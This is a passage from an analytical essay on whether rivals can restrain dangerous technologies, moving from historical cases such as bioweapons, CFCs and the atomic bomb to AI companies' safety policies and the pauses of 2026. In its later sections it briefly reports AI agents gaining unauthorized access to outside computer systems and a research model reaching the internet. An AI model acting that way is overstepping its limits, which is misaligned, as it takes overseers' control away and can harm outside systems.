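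However, the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have moved from 15.8 chips to about 158, and full cooperation would have been an equilibrium even with a range of 100 to 200. Because an AI catastrophe could do enormous harm, full cooperation between AI companies might therefore be an equilibrium despite a lot of uncertainty, provided that the companies counted enough of that harm as their own loss.

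Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when the uncertainty remains too large, the danger alone is not a deterrent, so people need to add penalties. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to help protect the ozone layer.

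## Whether societies have held back powerful technologies

Experiments in which students play for a few euros can't show whether a government or a company would give up a technology worth billions. History is a better guide, provided the cases involve real sacrifices, because refusing a technology that would never have worked shows little restraint.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, collects examples of such sacrifices in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a feasible technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them.

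The condition about motive makes the test stricter than safety requires. If a company shelved a dangerous AI model because it might kill the company's own staff, AI Impacts would not count the case, even though the decision would protect everyone else just as well.

By October 2023 the group's list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contained three cases that it had investigated.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
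|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | Large countries and global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The last two rows show that restraint can lead to deaths, so a long list of restrained technologies is not necessarily good news. AI Impacts named ozone-depleting chemicals, human genetic engineering and biological weapons as plausible cases it had not yet examined.

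### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. They were feasible, since American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. But a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from them. Some of Nixon's advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap alternative to the atomic bomb.

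The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield attributes this at least partly to a mistake. Soviet leaders believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat, but it had destroyed its weapons. They overestimated their rival's programme, as did the Americans who believed in the missile gap.

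In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit the truth until 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention has still achieved something, since no government now admits to having biological weapons. But the United States hardly needed the biological weapons it gave up, and the Soviet Union kept its own for about twenty years without anyone being able to prove it.

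### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or joining their DNA to that of tumour viruses. Biologists had the most to gain from these experiments, since they were competing for discoveries and prizes, but as far as anyone knows they all complied.

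About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would continue to avoid the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued detailed guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

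The biologists therefore paused for seven months but did not give up the technology. They also faced little commercial pressure, since Genentech, the company that first used the method to make human insulin, was founded in 1976, after the pause had ended. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Asilomar with the present race, arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The contrast is plausible but overstated, because most biotechnology companies said they would follow the 1976 guidelines even though these bound only researchers with government funding.

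### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations called for a ban in a non-binding declaration. In January 2018 Chinese scientists reported that they had cloned two monkeys, which suggests that human cloning is possible, though it would be extremely dangerous for the mothers and children. No one has produced good evidence that a person has been cloned.

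Restraint over editing human embryos has been less complete. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him. A third edited child had been born by the time a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

Grace notes that countries barely pursue human genetic engineering, although it might make them more competitive, and that they mostly hold back without an explicit agreement. Barnett and colleagues reply that the advantage would take decades to arrive. They have a point, because a government that paid for edited babies this year would wait twenty years for them to grow up. Parents also have alternatives to editing. The father of the first gene-edited twins had HIV, for example, but doctors already knew how to prevent him from passing it to his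 children.

He Jiankui kept his work quiet until the gene-edited twins were born, but he had to admit to it to become famous for it. A scientist who wants credit for breaking a rule has to provide evidence of having done so, but an army that breaks one doesn't need to.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Companies had sold CFCs for decades for refrigerators, foams and spray cans. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The protocol required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to stop making almost all CFCs by 1996 and poorer countries to do so by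 2010.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99 percent. Monitoring has also exposed cheating. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, even though reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

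CFCs don't fit AI Impacts' test neatly, because companies had already developed and sold them. Giving them up was also a smaller sacrifice than it looks, since the American government expected preventing skin cancers to save the country far more than replacing the chemicals would cost.

The manufacturers, though, stood to lose a profitable business. DuPont, the largest, opposed regulation for years. It stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when strict rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely again. This supports Drago's argument that whether a technology has a substitute can depend on what people choose to fund. It also weakens the claim that governments can act only once a substitute is ready.

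### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to detect an infection by mirror bacteria. The predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might also be unable to eat mirror bacteria.

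The biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass started working towards a mirror cell around 2018. In December 2024 they joined dozens of scientists in warning publicly that nobody should create one. The warning was published in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who rarely call for bans. They would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror bacteria did not pose unacceptable risks. Several other signatories had also hoped to create mirror organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

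The warning quickly had an effect. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders said they would not pay for such work. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

In July 2026 the American government banned federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research. Wain-Hobson (2026) notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that a footnote in the policy includes the creation of mirror organisms among them. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be refused new grants for five years. The rules do not cover privately funded work, and restricting it would require a new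 law. No government had yet passed a law against mirror life.

So far, nobody has had a strong incentive to build mirror life. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the technology as not currently feasible, and some scientists think it is more than ten years away. Its main practical benefit would probably be mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body does not break them down easily. Chemists can already make some of these molecules without a living mirror cell.

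But the technology is getting closer. BBC Science Focus quotes a March 2026 finding by the United Nations' scientific advisory board that laboratories have built several of the parts needed for a mirror cell, including enzymes. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in *Nature* about how far to restrict research on such parts, which may be useful in themselves but also bring a mirror cell nearer.

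In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. They expect few reliable warning signs. They advise the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so. This makes sense if mirror bacteria would kill people on every side, since a country would gain nothing by making them first. Grace calls this situation a suicide race.

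Even so, Kalra and colleagues think some people might still try. A suicide race discourages only people who recognise it as one, and these people might reject the warnings, believe they could control the risks, or want a weapon.

### The atomic bomb

The Allied scientists who built the atomic bomb did not hold back, even after the danger that had prompted the project disappeared. Many had feared that Germany would get the bomb first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Leo Szilard, urging President Roosevelt to support research. Roosevelt approved a major programme in October 1941.

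The German government decided against a similar effort in 1942. Its advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that the workers and materials were needed elsewhere. That summer the American physicist Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs might start falling in 1943. British intelligence had largely stopped worrying about a German bomb by the end of 1943, but American officials wanted proof, which they got in November 1944 when a mission led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit seized documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's recollection that the seizure came eight months before the first American test.

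The physicist Joseph Rotblat went from Britain to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, so that Hitler would not be the only leader with one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls his shock when General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

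Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed in building a bomb. Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* notes that a few others, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused to join at all.

Rotblat later gave several reasons why the others stayed. The one he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use the bomb. Rotblat wrote this forty years later and, having left himself, had an obvious interest in how he compared with those who stayed, but his list includes respectable reasons as well as selfish ones.

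This looks like what Hughes called technological momentum. By 1944 the project had huge factories and thousands of trained people and was close to succeeding, and its leaders found a new use for the bomb when the original one disappeared. But momentum is only part of the explanation, because the United States was still fighting Japan, which gave its government a strong reason to finish the bomb regardless of the money already spent. The better evidence of momentum is that scientists who had joined because of Germany stayed on, even though some of them said they thought the project should have stopped.

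Secrecy also made it hard for others to follow Rotblat's example. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets. He could disprove the charge, but they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In 1974 and 2024, by contrast, biologists announced their objections together and in public, so each could see that others would stop too.

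Belfield argues that the race for the bomb, like the later missile race, rested on a mistake, and that the scientists' advocacy may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The American project cost 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with the help of spies inside the project. If the first bomb had come in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, the two countries might have found it easier to agree on controls.

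Belfield presents this last point as speculation, and events could have gone the other way. Two hostile superpowers might have raced each other from the start, and one of them might have used the bomb in a war before anyone had seen what it did to a city. But Germany's decision is a problem for determinists. Germany was a great power at war, with some of the world's best physicists, and it decided not to pursue a weapon more powerful than any that existed. This was still a choice, although AI Impacts would not count it as a resisted temptation because Germany made it to save time and resources.

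### When restraint has been easier

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Gain from going ahead | Could outsiders see a breach? | Was there a substitute? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Rarely | Nuclear weapons, for some | The United States stopped and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Recombinant DNA | Earlier discoveries | Usually, once scientists published | Safer experiments | Scientists paused for months, then followed rules |
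| Cloned or edited babies | Small or slow to arrive | Often, if the scientist wanted credit | Other fertility treatments | No known clones, three known edited children |
| CFCs | Large for manufacturers | Yes, by measuring the air | Other chemicals | Countries almost eliminated them |
| Mirror bacteria | Uncertain | Probably not in time | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Nobody is known to be trying |
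| Atomic bomb | Very large in wartime | No | None | The United States built it |

Restraint was easier when the gain was small, when others could see a breach, or when people could get most of what they wanted in another way. None of these conditions held for the atomic bomb. But there are only six cases, and they differ in several ways, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

Nuclear weapons after 1945 are a harder test, because the gain was large and the technology clearly worked. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) says that countries undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This record counts against Barnett and colleagues' use of the bomb as their example of a technology that nobody could hold back. Some of the countries that held back relied on an ally's weapons as a kind of substitute, and others gave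 in to pressure or had barely started. Several other countries still built enough warheads to cause a catastrophe.

### Which cases people remember

Maas thinks people underestimate how often societies hold back powerful technologies, because dangerous weapons that were never built are much less well known than those that were. For example, few people have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when the people who abandoned it were actually worried about the risks.

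The opposite bias is just as likely, where someone looking for examples of restraint counts technologies that failed for ordinary reasons. Maas's list includes electric cars, which he says lost popularity in the United States after the 1900s partly because buyers thought petrol engines were more masculine. But petrol cars could also go much further before refuelling. His list also includes a 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been of little military use because smaller bombs could already destroy any city. Maas accepts that in some of his cases people simply thought the technology was too expensive or unworkable.

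Secret breaches add to this bias. In 1980, most people would have considered the Biological Weapons Convention a success because they did not know it was being violated. Some of today's apparent successes may also look worse when governments open their archives.

To count fairly, researchers would list every technology that met AI Impacts' first two conditions, then calculate what share of them people had refused. Nobody has made such a list. Maas's figure for nuclear programmes comes closest, because it includes countries that went ahead as well as those that stopped. But it also includes programmes that governments only considered, which makes restraint look more common. The other cases can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

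### Is a delay enough?

A determinist can accept all these examples but call them delays. The moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted months, He Jiankui edited embryos with CRISPR within a few years of its invention, and someone may eventually make mirror bacteria. Different people have independently invented the same thing at about the same time, which suggests that if one scientist refuses, another can take over.

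Grace thinks people often treat temporary delays as worthless. If researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of discovering how to make a dangerous technology safe, a delay of seven months gives them about a 3 percent chance of doing so in time. A delay of ten years gives them a 40 percent chance, and thirty years gives them 79 percent.

This calculation assumes that people use the time to reduce the danger. The biologists at Asilomar did, and so did the chemical companies that developed substitutes for CFCs, but the Soviet Union used the years after 1972 to build weapons. Delaying a useful technology also does harm. Grace notes that from the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

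### How AI compares

The gains from AI are much larger and quicker than in most of these cases. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later. Nuclear power stations take much longer to pay off, so fewer people lost out when governments restricted them. Maas says restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during development, one institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these features weak or absent for AI.

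The gain from the most dangerous systems might be smaller than the gain from AI as a whole. The restraints that worked were often narrow. Governments banned biological weapons without banning microbiology, and chemists can make mirror molecules without making mirror bacteria. If AI systems that are safe enough could provide most of the medical and economic benefits, they would be a substitute for the dangerous ones. They would be a poor substitute if a government wanted military superiority, or if the same abilities made AI both useful and dangerous.

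AI development is also only partly visible. Large data centres are easier to find than a secret germ laboratory, but nobody can tell from outside what the models in them can do, whereas scientists can detect CFC production from measurements of the atmosphere. If dangerous AI came to need much less computing power, as Rendall and colleagues expect, checking compliance would become more like looking for biological weapons.

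Unlike CFCs or cloning, AI could cause a catastrophe that kills the people responsible. That should make it easier to refuse than the technologies in the cases AI Impacts collects, where the harm falls on others. Concern for their own safety apparently led the most likely inventors of mirror life to hold back, but they became convinced of the danger while the technology was still years away and had earned them little. AI developers would have to reach a similar conclusion about systems they can already build or soon will, and many of them expect to control the risks.

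## What AI companies and governments have done under competition

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

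No leading developer paused because of the letter. Altman said the next month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

Developers did not stop when asked to in the 2023 letter, but this does not show that fear of rivals was the reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023. It argues that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so they would have had no good use for the extra time. If Amodei held that view in 2023, Anthropic would have refused to pause even with a guarantee that its rivals would stop. In that case, the letter's failure was not a failed stag hunt,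 in which each company would have stopped if it had trusted the others to stop. However, Amodei gave this explanation three years later, and he has an interest in defending what his company did.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies' written safety policies are better evidence on this point, because some of them state in advance how a rival's behaviour would change the company's commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. The 2023 policy already allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

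The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy contained a wider exception in a footnote. If another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge that total risk and press the American government to act.

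In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. The revised policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Time magazine reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

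The condition about being ahead leaves a large gap. If two companies followed this rule and each believed it was slightly behind the other, neither would have to pause, however dangerous they thought their models were.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has a similar clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

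That last requirement limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 10, OpenAI's scored 8, and a rival released a dangerous system with safeguards that scored 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above 3, but no further unless the rival lowered its own. If other companies had the same clause, they could do likewise, and the least careful developer would determine how far everyone else's standards could fall.

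Both companies' exceptions rely on the replaceability argument, since they assume that adding to a danger does little harm once somebody else has created it. That may be wrong, because a second system that can help people make weapons gives them another chance to find safeguards they can defeat.

The exceptions could also discourage recklessness, because a company that cuts its safeguards gains less of an advantage if its rivals can cut theirs in response. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain each other in much the same way. But the threat works only on a company that fears the resulting race, so it would not deter a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary.

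### The first pauses of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a share listing days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep its accompanying pledge, because it applied only if every rival did the same.

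The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had spoken to many of them and said they did not want a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes the request as preparation for future coordination.

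John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This can help the players in a stag hunt trust each other. But the employees gave up little by signing, so Aumann's doubts about promises apply to the statement too.

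The American government had already delayed the companies' products. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. Both companies remained leaders in the field. But the government was restricting access to finished models and had not tried to slow the training of new ones.

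Over the summer, the leading companies disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework.

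Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if its staff followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this reversed the companies' usual roles. OpenAI announced a slowdown just after its closest rival had publicly declined one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no company can slow down alone.

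OpenAI may have paused largely for its own benefit, though. A company that loses control of a system on its own network is among the most likely victims. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. The pause shows that danger to a company can briefly outweigh competition. It is weaker evidence that a company would slow down to prevent harm mostly to other people.

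### The chief executives agree

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned that AI might soon kill everyone. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Both this and the security incidents had alarmed him. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

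He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and the company could not remove a finding from their reports just because it was unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

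Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support within a day or so. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators. A safety measure that required relatively little sacrifice had spread from one company to its main rival almost at once, as Amodei's "race to the top" would predict. A commitment to go slower would have required much more, and none of them said how much slower they would go.

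On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company stopped because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During the pause OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

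OpenAI was changing its rules as well. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that older policies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, had focused mainly on the release of finished models and not on their development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Rules that cover only releases leave competing companies free to build ever more dangerous models for their own use.

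On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In December, the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

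The accord shows that even a government determined to stay ahead of China can get rivals to accept common checks. But better auditing doesn't by itself slow anyone down, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected a slowdown when the chief executives proposed one. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that he told journalists the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep the lead. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

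China's government also criticized the proposal, calling it fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

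The Chinese government had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and he wanted to keep American limits on chip exports. He had also said coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing America's lead. Chinese officials could reasonably read this as an offer of more safety if China stayed in second place.

Grace's game with a 50 percent chance of destruction shows why such an offer might fail. A side that builds alone in that game expects to lose 1 unit. If refraining together would leave China permanently behind, and China counted this as a loss of 2 units, it would do better to build even if it were certain that the United States would refrain. More trust would not solve this problem, but the United States might solve it by offering something in return, such as access to chips.

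The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports how Amodei ranks possible agreements between governments by difficulty. The easiest would be to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares this limit to Cold War limits on missiles, and thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The hardest would be to slow or pause AI development as a whole.

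The two governments have since taken some small steps. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Both governments had dismissed a slowdown in September, and by November they were at least talking about limits, though that is easier than imposing them.

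### Antitrust law and investors

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly might count as such a restriction. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), citing Wired, reports that OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break the law. Amodei wanted the American government to grant an exemption. Altman answered that companies did not need one to begin making AI safer.

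They can both be right. A company can slow down without an agreement, either on its own or in response to what it sees a rival doing, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The law becomes an obstacle when companies want to agree on a common speed.

An antitrust exemption would have its own dangers. The leading companies might, for example, choose a limit that they could easily meet but smaller rivals could not. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported pacing provided that no small group of organizations could control it. If a government set the limit by law, the companies would not need an agreement or an exemption.

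Investors also put pressure on AI companies. Martin points out in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown. OpenAI had already said that safety concerns would delay its share listing. Anthropic went ahead with its own on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any company in history. New shareholders who expected rapid growth may be impatient with a company that chooses to grow more slowly.

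Martin also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. He thinks this explains why the industry's leaders talk about pacing instead of pausing indefinitely. But this belief is the weakest form of the inevitability claim, and it is compatible with a long delay.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data.

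UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a more capable model. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted stronger security and better alignment first. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 others. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Smaller research projects continued, so it expected to recover some of the lost time.

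Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency extend the period. He compares such waits to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

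The time gained depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it would double the speed of research, then during a 14-day wait, people and older models do work that would have taken 7 days with the new model, so progress falls 7 days behind. If it would make research ten times as fast, progress falls almost 13 days behind. A 90-day wait would put progress 45 days behind in the first case and 81 in the second. So the rule slows progress most when recursive self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters most.

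As far as outsiders know, no rival had matched the six-week delay by 5 December. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They announced no new delay, but said that their September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that they often made important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

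The table compares this delay with three earlier ones from 2026.

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Its Mythos model | About four months |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September to October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
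| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

These delays refute the strongest version of the competitive view, in which a company that slows down at all loses everything. They don't show that a leading developer could withstand a delay of one or two years, which is what Amodei hoped to gain, since six weeks is less than an eighth of one year.

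Amodei's remarks about Mythos suggest how long a company might be able to hold back a model without losing its lead. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that holding Mythos back had probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months. If a company is four months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about a third of its lead. A one-year delay would put it eight months behind, unless its rivals slowed too or depended on copying its discoveries.

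The delay also did little harm to Anthropic's sales in the short run. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, as Tech Trenches notes. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved.

### Checking that a pause is real

Outsiders cannot easily confirm a pause. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

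In the prospectus for its share listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did reschedule something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The listing therefore gave Anthropic a reason to be truthful as well as a reason to hurry. But the prospectus also shows that the delay was already known by the end of November, and that it was partly meant to protect a valuable product.

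The 14-day wait is harder to check because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators could examine those decisions. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warned in September that such auditing would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies made firm, public commitments.

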